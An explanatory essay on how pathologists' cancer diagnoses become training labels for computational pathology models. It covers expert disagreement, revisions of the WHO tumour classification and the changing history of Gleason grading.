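# What a model learns from expert labels when the diagnostic categories are revised: the case of cancer

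## How a cancer diagnosis becomes a training label

Computational pathology builds software to read digital images of tissue. Research teams train most of its diagnostic models on thousands of slides that pathologists have already diagnosed. The diagnosis attached to each slide is its label, and training adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. Pathologists make these diagnoses by comparing tissue with published definitions, which expert committees revise every few years. They also disagree about some tissue, and some tumours that clearly meet the definition of cancer would never have harmed the patient. It is therefore hard to say what a model trained on these labels has learned.

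### From tissue to label

When a doctor finds a polyp during colon screening and removes it, nobody can observe what it would have done if left in place. Doctors treat most people in whom they find a cancer or a precursor of one, which is why, according to Srivastava, Koay and colleagues (2019) in *Cancer overdiagnosis*, the undisturbed course of a single lesion is so hard to study.

A technician fixes the polyp in formalin, sets it in wax, shaves off slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them so that the cells show up under a microscope. Most of the polyp stays in the wax. A scanner may then turn the stained slice into a whole-slide image, a very large picture in which each pixel covers half a micrometre or less. The colours depend on the laboratory's reagents, the temperature of the room and the make of scanner.

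A pathologist examines the slide, usually for several minutes, and checks it against a list of written criteria, a process described in *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees* (Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues, 2023). The pathologist also uses the patient's clinical data and extra laboratory tests, and assigns a disease name only once the tissue meets the criteria for it. Often the tissue fits no category. The pathologist may then ask a colleague, order more tests, choose the category that suits the most important findings, or give a description and a cautious comment instead. The resulting report is written largely in free text, and any doubts the pathologist leaves out of it are lost.

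The report then goes into the hospital's laboratory database, and more information is lost for practical reasons. For *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) gathered 10,604 slides and their reports from hospitals in Italy and the Netherlands to train models on coeliac disease, lung cancer and colon cancer. They note that most such databases store documents and follow the hospital's workflow, so a researcher cannot just search for every slide with a given diagnosis. The Dutch reports described a whole block of tissue, which could include several slides, so the team had to match each finding to the right image. They also translated the reports into English and removed the patients' family history and personal data.

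Each colon report was reduced to one or more of five labels: adenocarcinoma (cancer of gland-forming tissue), high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal tissue that does not count as cancer), low-grade dysplasia, hyperplastic polyp and normal tissue. These labels leave out comments such as "difficult case, colleague disagrees", the date of the diagnosis and the definition that the pathologist had in mind. Each label also applies to the entire image, although the region that prompted it may take up only 1–2% of the area. Researchers accept this because reading a report takes up to a minute, while going through a whole slide easily takes half an hour.

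Marini and colleagues tested how much error this process can tolerate by randomly corrupting between 1% and 50% of the labels, and found that performance held up until about 10% were wrong. This suggests that occasional copying mistakes do little harm. But they counted a label as wrong if it differed from the one a medical expert had assigned, so the experiment could not detect the expert's own mistakes. Random errors are also easier to tolerate because they mostly cancel out. Marini and colleagues concede that ambiguous reports are more likely than plain ones to be mislabeled, and errors concentrated in one kind of case can teach a model to make the same mistake consistently.

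Training on these labels is supervised learning, which Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, explain as learning from examples whose desired output is known. The model is a function *f* with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in an image *x* and returns a score for each possible label. A penalty *L* measures how far the scores fall from the recorded label *y*, and training repeatedly adjusts the values to make the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) across all the examples as small as possible. This calculation does not use the patient's later health. With the usual penalties, the best *f* can do is return the proportion of similar-looking images that carried each label. Where the label covers a whole slide, a common method cuts the image into patches and treats the slide as positive if at least one patch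 is positive, so the model must learn which patches matter.

Engineers often call the labels "ground truth". Zabihollahy and colleagues describe ground truth as a surrogate for a gold standard, the most accurate information obtainable, which in cancer would take long follow-up and molecular testing to establish. A more neutral name is "reference standard", meaning the answers against which someone scores a model or a doctor. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, notes that a model trained on scans labelled by one expert radiologist may reproduce that radiologist's opinion every time.

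### Who writes the definitions

The main source of definitions is the World Health Organization's Classification of Tumours, a series of reference books that pathologists call the Blue Books. The WHO's Executive Board started the project in 1956 so that doctors, cancer registries and trials in different countries would use the same names for the same tumours. The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) now runs the series. According to its *Objective and historical perspective*, the first edition, published between 1967 and 1981, was little more than a list of accepted terms with short descriptions of how each tumour looks. The third edition, in the 2000s, was the first to include genetic criteria in detail, and by the fourth a specific genetic alteration defined some tumours outright. The fifth edition ran from 2018 to 2026, and IARC (2026) announced the first volume of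 the sixth, on tumours of the digestive system, in July 2026. Specialist societies also write definitions; for instance, the International Society of Urological Pathology has revised the grading of prostate cancer at consensus conferences.

Volunteers do most of the writing, about 150 of them for each book according to Cree's *Onward and Upward for the Blue Books* (2018). For the fifth edition's classification of blood and lymphatic tumours, the editorial board picked 420, partly by their publication records (*The 5th edition of the World Health Organization Classification of Haematolymphoid Tumours*). Cree, who was then head of the programme, wrote that the older definitions rested on evidence "of the lowest level – essentially opinion, usually based on pattern recognition". IARC has since begun to map the evidence behind each tumour type. *Mapping the Evidence for the WHO Classification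 of Tumours*, the project's report to its European funders on CORDIS, states that the descriptions still depend largely on non-systematic literature searches by experts working in their spare time, very few of whom have formal training in weighing evidence.

*Exploratory evidence maps for the WHO Classification of Tumours 5th edition* (Giesen, del Águila Mejía and colleagues, 2024) graded the 1,434 studies cited in the chapter on lung tumours. It rated 87.7% as low-level evidence, mostly case series, case reports and narrative reviews, and only 4.1% as high-level. These figures make the field look worse than it is, because the scale was built for judging treatments and puts randomised trials at the top, and pathology offers few opportunities for such trials. A good case series can establish what a type of tumour looks like, but it is much weaker evidence of what that tumour would do if left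 untreated.

A diagnosis can also depend on the microscope, even when pathologists follow the same written criteria. Some definitions use the number of dividing cells per "high-power field", the area visible through the microscope at high magnification, which differs from one instrument to another. Cree notes that in extreme cases this difference alone might lead one pathologist to call a tumour malignant and another to call it benign. The Blue Books have been moving to counts per square millimetre.

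A published, dated change of this sort is a revision. A diagnosis's edition is the version of the classification in force when the pathologist made the diagnosis. Revisions can be large. *Changes in the 6th edition of the World Health Organization classification* (Arends, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that mucinous neoplasms of the appendix are now classified as malignant because some of them spread through the abdomen. The editors require a new tumour type to have at least two significant differences from the main type, which may be clinical, microscopic or molecular. Preferably, it should also differ in treatment or outcome.

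Diagnostic drift is a gradual change in how experts apply a category while its published definition stays the same. Suppose pathologists grow more afraid of missing melanomas and, over ten years, start diagnosing melanoma in moles they would once have called harmless. Labels from the end of the decade would then mean something different from those at the start, and there would be no published revision to show when the change happened.

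### The missing gold standard

In December 2019 the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician H. Gilbert Welch published *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their argument starts from a mismatch between two meanings of the word cancer. Patients and their doctors care about a process. In passages reprinted by Healthcare IT News, cancer in this sense is "a tumor destined to cause symptoms" and to kill if untreated. A pathologist has only what they call a "static observation", the look of some cells and their surroundings at one moment, and the labels come from that observation. An algorithm trained on them will therefore be more consistent than human readers, but its diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" about which tumours are dangerous.

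The Miami Herald opinion article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* predicts that AI will worsen the overdiagnosis of cancer. Its example is a Google Health system that had just outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms. The system's labels came from pathologists who had examined biopsies. If such a system picks up subtler abnormalities, the article argues, doctors will take more biopsies, and pathologists will have to rule on slighter irregularities. Some of those will meet the definition of cancer without being dangerous.

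Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of disease that meets the definition but would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. It differs from a false positive, which is a finding of disease where the definition is not met. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a patient who has a positive stool test, but whose colonoscopy then shows no cancer or polyps. An overdiagnosed patient does have a tumour that meets the criteria, and a second look at the slide will confirm it. An evaluation that uses pathologists' diagnoses as the reference standard therefore counts a model's false positives as errors and its overdiagnoses as correct answers.

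Adamson and Welch combine two different difficulties. The first is that pathologists disagree, far more over small early lesions than over large obvious tumours. The pathologist Andrew Beck, in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), cites agreement of 96% on invasive breast cancer and 48% on benign breast lesions with atypia. A panel of experts might reduce that disagreement. The second is that pathologists can agree completely and still be unable to tell whether a tumour will do harm, and a larger panel does not help with that. Adamson and Welch link the two by proposing to treat disagreement itself as a third category and suggesting that patients whose pathologists disagree can be more hopeful. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and their opinion article gives no figures for it.

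Gonzalez and colleagues are more willing than Adamson and Welch to accept the pathologist's judgment as the standard. Pathologists write the classifications for other pathologists to use, and include only features that a trained eye can recognise. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that, as long as doctors base treatment on those classifications, there may be no more reliable way to decide which category tissue belongs in. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Gonzalez and colleagues are discussing how to name tissue correctly, while Adamson and Welch are discussing how to predict what it will do. Which view is right for a given model depends on the model's target, the quantity or category that its designers want it to predict.

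### Four categories a model might acquire

A model that has learned to say "cancer" in the right places could have picked up any of four categories:

1. What these experts said: the verdicts of the particular pathologists who supplied the labels, with their habits and local customs.
2. What the definition then in force implied: the answer that a perfectly careful reader of the current edition would have reached from the same tissue.
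3. A biological type: a kind of tumour with its own mechanism, which would exist whether or not a committee had named it.
4. Disease that will do harm: tumours that would cause symptoms or death if nobody treated them.

The third is contentious among philosophers. Gonzalez and colleagues mention, without taking sides, the long dispute between "naturalists", who hold that biology settles what counts as a disease, and "normativists", who hold that human values come into it. The fourth is only partly a fact about the tissue. A slow tumour may kill a patient of fifty and be irrelevant to a patient of eighty-eight with a failing heart, and their slides could look identical.

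For many tumours, all four categories give the same answer. If a colon cancer has grown through the wall of the bowel and spread to the liver, any competent pathologist will call it adenocarcinoma, and so will a strict reader of any recent edition. The cells have acquired the ability to invade and spread, and without treatment they will very probably kill the patient. A model could therefore score perfectly on a thousand such tumours without revealing which of the four categories it had learned.

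Suppose a few of the polyp's abnormal cells have broken out of the glands into the lamina propria, the thin layer of connective tissue around them, but no deeper. This is a boundary case, one that experts, or successive editions, put in different categories. The diagnosis depends on where the pathologist works. Japanese pathologists often diagnose as malignant what Western pathologists might call high-grade dysplasia, according to Raul Gonzalez (2015), in *Colon (tumor & nontumor)*.

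The definition of cancer can change between editions of the WHO classification. *Evaluation of Dysplasia Grading in Colorectal Adenomas According to Current Guidelines*, a survey of pathologists in Türkiye, reports that the 2019 edition recommended the term high-grade dysplasia for polyps like this one. The sixth edition adds colorectal intramucosal adenocarcinoma, so at least some lesions once called dysplasia are now called cancer. In *Knowledge gaps in tubular gut tumours*, Nagtegaal, Montgomery and colleagues (2026) include the three new colorectal subtypes among the rare cancers that are still little studied.

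If invasion is the test, the biology suggests cancer, because the cells have crossed the basement membrane, the sheet that separates a gland from the tissue around it. In the mouth, the WHO treats that step as the mark of malignant transformation (Habibi-Tanha, Ménès and colleagues, 2026, *Biomarker-based machine learning for malignant transformation in oral potentially malignant disorders*). In the colon, the same step was not enough for a diagnosis of cancer under the WHO's 2019 edition.

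The polyp will almost certainly never spread. The Turkish survey cites a 2020 international reporting guideline that describes the risk of metastasis as negligible, and a study that followed 14 such polyps with poorly differentiated components and found no metastasis. That study was small, however, and in at least one other case single cells had infiltrated the lamina propria and the cancer later spread. *Quo Vadis colorectal intramucosal adenocarcinoma?* (Deshpande, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word adenocarcinoma for lesions with specific worrying features, such as invasion of blood vessels, and calling polyps that only have complex glands high-grade dysplasia, partly to spare patients unnecessary treatment.

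## Measuring how far experts agree on the same case

A training set normally holds one diagnosis for each slide. Researchers run a label audit to find out how often another expert would have given a different diagnosis. They hide the original diagnoses and ask several pathologists to read each slide without seeing one another's answers. The pathologists choose from a fixed list of categories, so differences in wording do not count as disagreement. In some audits, the same pathologists reread the slides months later, in a new order and without knowing they have seen them before.

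Researchers can compare two pathologists' diagnoses of the same slides, or one pathologist's first and second diagnoses. They can also compare each pathologist's diagnoses with a reference standard, usually the diagnosis agreed on by a small panel of specialists. The results depend heavily on the choice of slides. Most moles that doctors remove are plainly harmless, and pathologists seldom disagree about those. Research teams often include extra borderline cases, which gives better estimates for the difficult categories but makes overall agreement lower than it would be in routine hospital work.

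### Correcting for chance

A raw percentage of agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers each call 10 of 100 slides cancer, and they give the same answer on 90. If they had handed out their diagnoses at random, at those same rates, both would have said "cancer" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the slides and "not cancer" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would have agreed on 82% of the slides by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieved:

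κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The 0.44 here reflects considerable disagreement about which cases were cancer. The totals imply that the readers agreed on only five cancers, and that each diagnosed five more that the other called harmless.

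Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each reader had called 50 slides cancer and they had again agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappas from two audits with different slides are therefore hard to compare. For more than two readers, researchers often use Fleiss's kappa, which applies the same correction to the proportion of all pairs of readers who agree. They can also calculate it for a single category by treating all the other answers as one.

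### Eight experts and 792 suspicious lesions

*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) audited 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German university hospitals had removed because they suspected melanoma or wanted to rule it out. The hospitals enrolled cases consecutively, so the set resembles what such clinics see. The team invited 18 outside specialists, of whom 12 started and eight, with a median of 34 years' experience, finished. They each examined one scanned slide per lesion, along with details such as the patient's age, skin type and history of melanoma, and classified the lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (which has not grown below the outer layer of the skin), nevus (a mole) or something else.

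All eight experts gave the same diagnosis for 424 lesions, or 53.5%. Between five and seven agreed on another 296, and no more than four agreed on the remaining 72. Overall kappa was 0.70, but agreement varied widely between categories.

| Final label | Lesions | All eight agreed | No majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 97 (48.7%) | 37 (18.6%) | 0.73 |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 10 (13.7%) | 6 (8.2%) | 0.43 |
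| Nevus | 373 | 238 (63.8%) | 18 (4.8%) | 0.74 |
| Other | 147 | 79 (53.7%) | 11 (7.5%) | 0.81 |

Among invasive melanomas, agreement varied with thickness. The experts were unanimous on 74 of the 96 tumours thicker than a millimetre, but on only 23 of the 103 thinner ones. Skin cancer screening mostly finds thin and non-invasive melanomas.

For the 72 lesions where no diagnosis had a majority, the team used the answer of the panel's most experienced member, who labelled 37 of them invasive melanoma. Across all slides, this reader had diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel (28.9% of slides, against 18.8% for the lowest reader) and non-invasive melanoma least often. This one reader therefore decided the label of nearly a fifth of the invasive melanomas in the finished dataset, and a third of the thin ones. A different tie-breaker would probably have produced a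 noticeably different dataset from the same votes.

The panel's labels differed from the hospitals' own diagnoses for 118 lesions, or 14.9%. Hospital pathologists had called 53 of these invasive melanoma. The panel changed 27 of them to non-invasive melanoma, 15 to nevus and 11 to something else. It also reclassified 15 nevi as melanoma and six non-invasive melanomas as invasive. In 11 cases all eight experts agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the hospital's, which looks like a mistake by the hospital. The other differences are harder to interpret, because the panel had no special stains and no findings from before the operation, and a hospital pathologist may have had both.

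One hospital differed from the panel on 5.7% of its cases, while the five others with enough cases to compare differed on 17% to 20%. That hospital requires a second pathologist to confirm every melanoma. It also routinely stains doubtful lesions and often examines them under a special microscope before surgery, so the second reading may not explain the whole difference.

Other reviews have found more disagreement. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 1,491 lesions in which the diagnoses conflicted 33% of the time. In most of those conflicts, the reviewers downgraded the lesion to benign.

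### When the same pathologist reads the slide twice

The eight experts on the melanoma panel read each slide only once, so nobody can tell how often they would have changed their diagnoses on a second reading. Two large American studies provide better evidence on this question.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists in eight states. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240 biopsies, one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three specialists had already read all 240 independently and settled their differences in meetings. The participants matched this panel on 96% of readings for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), 48% for atypia (abnormal growth that falls short of DCIS) and 87% for benign tissue without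 atypia. When they disagreed with the panel on atypia, they chose a milder diagnosis about twice as often as a more serious one.

Overall agreement in the JAMA study of breast biopsies was 75.3%. Halasey reports in *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* that pathologists across the country were unhappy with the suggestion that nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. Their objection had merit, because atypia made up 30% of the test set but only 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice, and participants could not ask for more slides, extra stains or a second opinion.

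The panel was not an independent source of truth either. Before they met, its three members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the biopsies, and their first diagnoses matched the final consensus on atypia just 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence shows the panel's classifications predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do.

In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues had 187 pathologists in ten states each read 48 skin slides from another pool of 240. Between them, the pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms for each case, so the team sorted the terms into five classes according to the treatment each would call for. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again without knowing they had seen them before.

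| Class | Same pathologist, both readings | Two pathologists | Pathologist and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

The first two columns of percentages group cases by their class on the first reading, and the last column groups them by the panel's class. Pathologists who called a mole moderately abnormal on the first reading did so again only 35% of the time on the second. Across all classes, pathologists changed their own answer on 33% of the slides, while two different pathologists disagreed on 45%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain if one person had labelled everything. A dataset labelled by a single expert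 shows no disagreement, but its middle categories may be just as unstable.

*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a paper on a new way of imaging tissue, reports that pathologists who reread breast biopsies after several months gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (DCIS) and 53% of atypia.

The skin study also shows that easy cases can hide disagreement. About 83% of the pigmented skin lesions that pathologists see in practice belong to class I. After adjusting for that, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a specialist panel would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses of these lesions, but only 26%, 35% and 51% of those in classes II, III and IV, respectively.

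### Ten cases that discussion did not settle

A group of British and Irish breast pathologists tested whether experts who disagree after a quick look at a case agree once they have discussed it. They studied columnar cell lesions, in which tall, column-shaped cells line the small ducts and lobules of the breast. The pathologist has to decide whether the cells are atypical. In the UK, a woman without atypia goes back to routine screening. A woman with flat epithelial atypia, the usual form in these lesions, has more tissue removed. If that tissue contains no cancer, she then has a mammogram every year for five years.

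In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues chose ten lesions on which a local group of pathologists had disagreed, and showed them to 13 specialists. The specialists were unanimous on two. They then discussed all ten in two online meetings and voted again, with nine or eleven of them voting on each lesion, and were unanimous on four.

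The majority switched sides on two of the other six lesions. One went from 7–6 in favour of atypia to 6–3 against, and the other went from 10–3 in favour to 6–3 against. Absences alone cannot explain the larger swing, because even if all four missing voters had been among the ten who originally favoured atypia, at least three of the remaining specialists must have changed their minds. Another lesion ended at 5–4.

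The discussions showed why some cases remained unresolved. Participants disagreed about whether small projections into the duct were true micropapillae, which suggest atypia, or just heaped-up cells. They also disagreed about whether loss of polarity, meaning that the cells no longer line up in an orderly way, counted for or against atypia. Later outcomes could not settle these cases either, because the team had picked only women whose further tissue was benign and whose next mammogram was normal.

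Extra evidence did resolve the disagreement over one lesion. Participants voted 8–5 for atypia before the meetings and 8–3 afterwards. The group then ordered special stains, which showed a uniform population of abnormal cells, and the participants agreed that the lesion was atypical.

These ten cases show that experienced people can look at the same tissue for a long time, explain their reasoning to one another and still disagree. The cases were unusually hard, so they can't be used to estimate how often discussion fails to produce agreement in ordinary work.

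### Slips, thresholds and gaps in the definition

Experts may disagree for different reasons. The simplest is a slip, where a reader overlooks something or clicks the wrong box and would change the answer if a colleague pointed it out. One biopsy in the American breast study was mostly DCIS with a tiny area of invasion. Two of the three panel members missed that area at first, and the panel confirmed it when they met.

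Readers who see the same abnormality may also have different thresholds for how much of it justifies a more serious name. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists graded more than 400 slides, and some tended to give low grades and others high ones. Training seems to affect the threshold. Greco and colleagues cite work by Kerr and others in which specialists in skin pathology gave the same lesions more serious diagnoses than general pathologists did, and specialists who saw more of these lesions were more severe still. A whole profession's threshold can also change over decades.

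In other cases, the written criteria do not settle the diagnosis. They may leave out a feature, or not specify which of two conflicting features counts for more. Even a perfectly attentive reader with no tendency to be strict or lenient would have to supply their own rule. Several of the columnar cell lesions seem to be like this.

An audit can help separate these causes of disagreement. If readers contradict themselves on a second reading, much of the disagreement comes from slips or wavering. If each reader is consistent but some are stricter than others on nearly every slide, they have different thresholds. Gaps in the definition are easiest to see when readers have to give reasons, as they did in the columnar cell meetings. The separation is never clean, because a reader with a fixed threshold will still waver over a lesion right at that threshold.

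Changing the definition can reduce disagreement without anyone looking at the slides again. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018) classified the readings of 116 invasive melanomas from the skin study under two editions of the American Joint Committee on Cancer's staging manual. The older edition separated the thinnest, lowest-risk melanomas from the rest by thickness, ulceration and the presence of dividing cells, which pathologists find hard to identify reliably in thin tumours. The newer edition dropped the dividing-cell criterion and lowered the thickness limit from 1.0 to 0.8 mm. Agreement between pairs of pathologists on the lowest-risk group rose from 41% to 51%, and agreement between two readings by the same pathologist rose from 59% to 64%.

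Clear numerical rules and practice can raise agreement. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to judge whether the proportion of cells carrying the protein PD-L1 was above a fixed limit. They gave the same answer on consecutive days for 95.9% of samples with a limit of 1%, and for 91.4% with a limit of 50%. Some of them may have remembered the samples from the day before.

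Greater agreement is not the same as greater accuracy, however. A rule that told pathologists to call every mole harmless would produce perfect agreement.

### What a majority vote can remove

A majority vote works well against slips if readers make them independently. If each reader is wrong on 10% of slides, a majority of three will be wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. But readers often miss the same thing because it is hard to see. The three breast specialists would have voted two to one to record the tiny invasion as DCIS, and they got the label right only by discussing the case.

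Voting does not remove differences in threshold. If every lesion has a severity that readers perceive perfectly, and each reader says "melanoma" when it exceeds a personal threshold, then the majority of an odd number of readers will say "melanoma" exactly when the severity exceeds the median threshold. Adding readers from the same background gives a steadier estimate of that background's typical threshold, but it cannot show whether that threshold is right. A panel of skin specialists would probably label more lesions as melanoma than an equally large panel of general pathologists, and each panel's labels could look very reliable.

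When the definition doesn't settle a case, a larger panel only measures more precisely how experts divide on it. If 54% of all breast pathologists would call a lesion atypical, close to 54% of a panel of a thousand will do so. That percentage is useful information about the profession, but labeling the lesion "atypical" because a majority chose it adds no information about the tissue.

Extra readers solved only part of the problem in a simulation that Cutler and Kolter summarise. Several of the researchers behind the breast study ran the simulation, which covered different ways to obtain second opinions. When every biopsy received a second opinion, the misclassification rate fell from 24.7% to 18%, so more than two-thirds of the original misclassifications remained.

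Researchers could also discard the disputed cases, but this can remove much of the data. Fuchs and Buhmann (2016), in *Computational Pathology*, asked five pathologists whether each of 180 cell nuclei from kidney tumours was normal or cancerous, and the pathologists disagreed on 75. The discarded cases would also be the difficult ones, which matter most for training a model. Researchers can't simply keep the labels of the most confident experts either. When Fuchs and Buhmann showed some nuclei again, flipped and rotated, a pathologist who was always certain changed 30% of the answers, while a very cautious one changed 18%. An expert's confidence in a particular case is still somewhat informative. In the American breast study, readings made with more confidence matched the panel 79% of the time, and the others 60%.

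### Estimating how reliable each reader is

A simple vote gives every reader equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model that estimates each reader's reliability from the readings themselves. It assumes that every case has one true class, which nobody observes. Each reader has a table of error rates, for example a 10% chance of saying "nevus" when the truth is melanoma. Once the true class is fixed, the model treats the readers' answers as independent of one another. The probability that the true class is *k* is then proportional to

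π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *a*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *a*₂) × …

where π(*k*) is how common class *k* is, *a*₁ is the first reader's answer, and θ₁(*k*, *a*₁) is how often that reader gives this answer when the truth is *k*.

Nobody knows the readers' error rates in advance, so a computer estimates them in rounds. It first treats the majority vote on each case as the truth and calculates how often each reader departs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable class of every case, giving more weight to the readers who seem reliable. It re-estimates the error rates from the new classes and repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

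The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose that half of all lesions are melanomas, and that Anna recognises 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless lesions. Ben and Carla each recognise 60% and raise a false alarm on 40%. If Anna says "melanoma" and the other two say "harmless", the product for melanoma is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and for harmless it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. Because the starting odds are equal, the chance that the lesion is a melanoma is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%.

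This is a sensible way to deal with careless or poorly trained readers. But the model is not given the true diagnoses, so in practice it rates readers as reliable if they usually agree with the others. If a panel has six strict specialists and two lenient generalists, the estimated truth will follow the specialists, and the generalists will appear to miss melanomas. If the numbers are reversed, the specialists will appear to raise false alarms, even though the tissue and everyone's habits are the same.

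Assuming that each case has one hidden true class causes more trouble when the definition does not supply one. Before their meetings, any two of the columnar cell specialists agreed on average about 64% of the time, which is roughly what would happen if each were right 76% of the time. With that accuracy and equal starting odds, the model gives a probability of atypia above 99.9% after a 10–3 vote for it. Yet the lesion that received that vote had a 6–3 majority against atypia after the specialists discussed it. The model counts every additional vote as new evidence about a fact, so it can give a near-certain answer while the experts are still changing their minds.

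Later versions also estimate how difficult each case is, which makes them less overconfident, but they still assume that a right answer exists. Fuchs and Buhmann noted that there was not yet good evidence that such methods beat a simple majority vote in real applications. Teams can keep the individual votes alongside the merged label whichever method they use. If they record only "atypical", the training set doesn't distinguish the lesion with the 10–3 vote from a unanimous one.

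## Finding out which definition each label was made under

Two labels can also conflict because the pathologists followed different definitions. Research teams often build datasets from hospital archives that go back decades, partly because old slides come with years of follow-up. A prostate biopsy that one pathologist graded 6 in 1991 may look quite different from one that another graded 6 in 2021. Kappa and majority votes don't reveal this, because they use labels from people who read the same slides with the same list of categories.

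Some changes of definition are easy to allow for. Others leave the old labels impossible to update unless the hospital has kept the tissue.

### What a revision does to an old label

The easiest change to handle is a new name for the same cases. In 2014 the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) adopted new prostate cancer grades, in which every tumour with a Gleason score of 8 belongs to Grade Group 4. A lookup table is enough to convert those labels.

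A revision can also combine categories or divide them. According to Arends and colleagues, the WHO's sixth edition on digestive tumours consolidates the types of gastric dysplasia and separates cancers of the bile ducts inside the liver into a small-duct and a large-duct type. A lookup table can merge old labels, but it can't split the old label for these bile duct cancers, which covers both types. Unless the original report mentions the type, someone has to look at the slide again.

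When a committee moves a threshold, the categories keep their names, but some cases near the threshold move from one category to the other. The old labels don't show which cases would move, so updating the labels requires rereading the slides.

A committee may instead base a definition on a new measurement, usually a genetic test. Recent editions define some leukaemias and several brain tumours this way. Even a perfect reading of the slide may not reveal the test result. If the hospital never ran the test and has no tissue left, nobody can say which category the case now belongs to.

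| Change | Example | What it takes to update an old label |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Gleason score 8 becomes Grade Group 4 | A lookup table |
| Merger | One category replaces several types of gastric dysplasia | A lookup table |
| Split | Bile duct cancer in the liver becomes two types | The original report, or the slide |
| Moved threshold | Sieve-like prostate glands go up a grade | The slide and someone to reread it |
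| New measurement | A gene rearrangement defines a leukaemia | An old test result, or stored tissue |

A single revision often mixes several of these, as the history of prostate grading shows.

### How Gleason grades changed

In 1966 the pathologist Donald Gleason was grading prostate tumours for a group of American treatment trials. The arrangement of a tumour's glands predicted the patient's outcome better than the appearance of individual cells or the number of dividing cells. Gleason sorted the arrangements into five patterns, from neat, densely packed glands (pattern 1) to tissue with almost no glands (pattern 5). Most prostate cancers contain more than one pattern, so the Gleason score adds the most common pattern to the second most common. A tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7.

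Doctors in Gleason's day found most prostate cancers either late, from symptoms, or by accident, when surgeons removed tissue to relieve urinary problems. They had no blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) and no stain for basal cells, the outer layer of a normal gland. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025), in *Current grading of prostate cancer*, suggest that some of the lowest-scoring tumours from the 1960s to the 1980s would now be diagnosed as adenosis, a harmless crowding of glands. Some of the oldest samples may therefore be labelled as cancer even though a modern pathologist would see none.

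ISUP made the first major changes at a conference in 2005. It advised pathologists to give scores below 5 on needle biopsies "rarely, if ever", and it moved most cribriform glands (sheets of cells with several holes, like a sieve) to pattern 4. *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System in a Cohort* (Faraj, Bezerra and colleagues, 2016) reports that fused and poorly formed glands also moved to pattern 4, and that single cells moved from pattern 3 to pattern 5. Because the lowest patterns were now almost never used, the lowest score in practice became 6, although the scale officially starts at 2.

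A second conference, in 2014, moved the remaining small cribriform glands to pattern 4 and adopted the Grade Groups:

| Grade Group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 or less |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 |

This renames score 8, merges 9 with 10 and splits 7. A hospital database that recorded "3 + 4" converts easily, but one that recorded only "7" does not. The new names also cannot undo the change in patterns. A tumour with small cribriform glands that scored 3 + 3 = 6 in 2010 converts to Grade Group 1, although a pathologist who followed the 2014 rules would have put it in Grade Group 2 or higher. (Some doctors would go further and stop calling Grade Group 1 cancer.)

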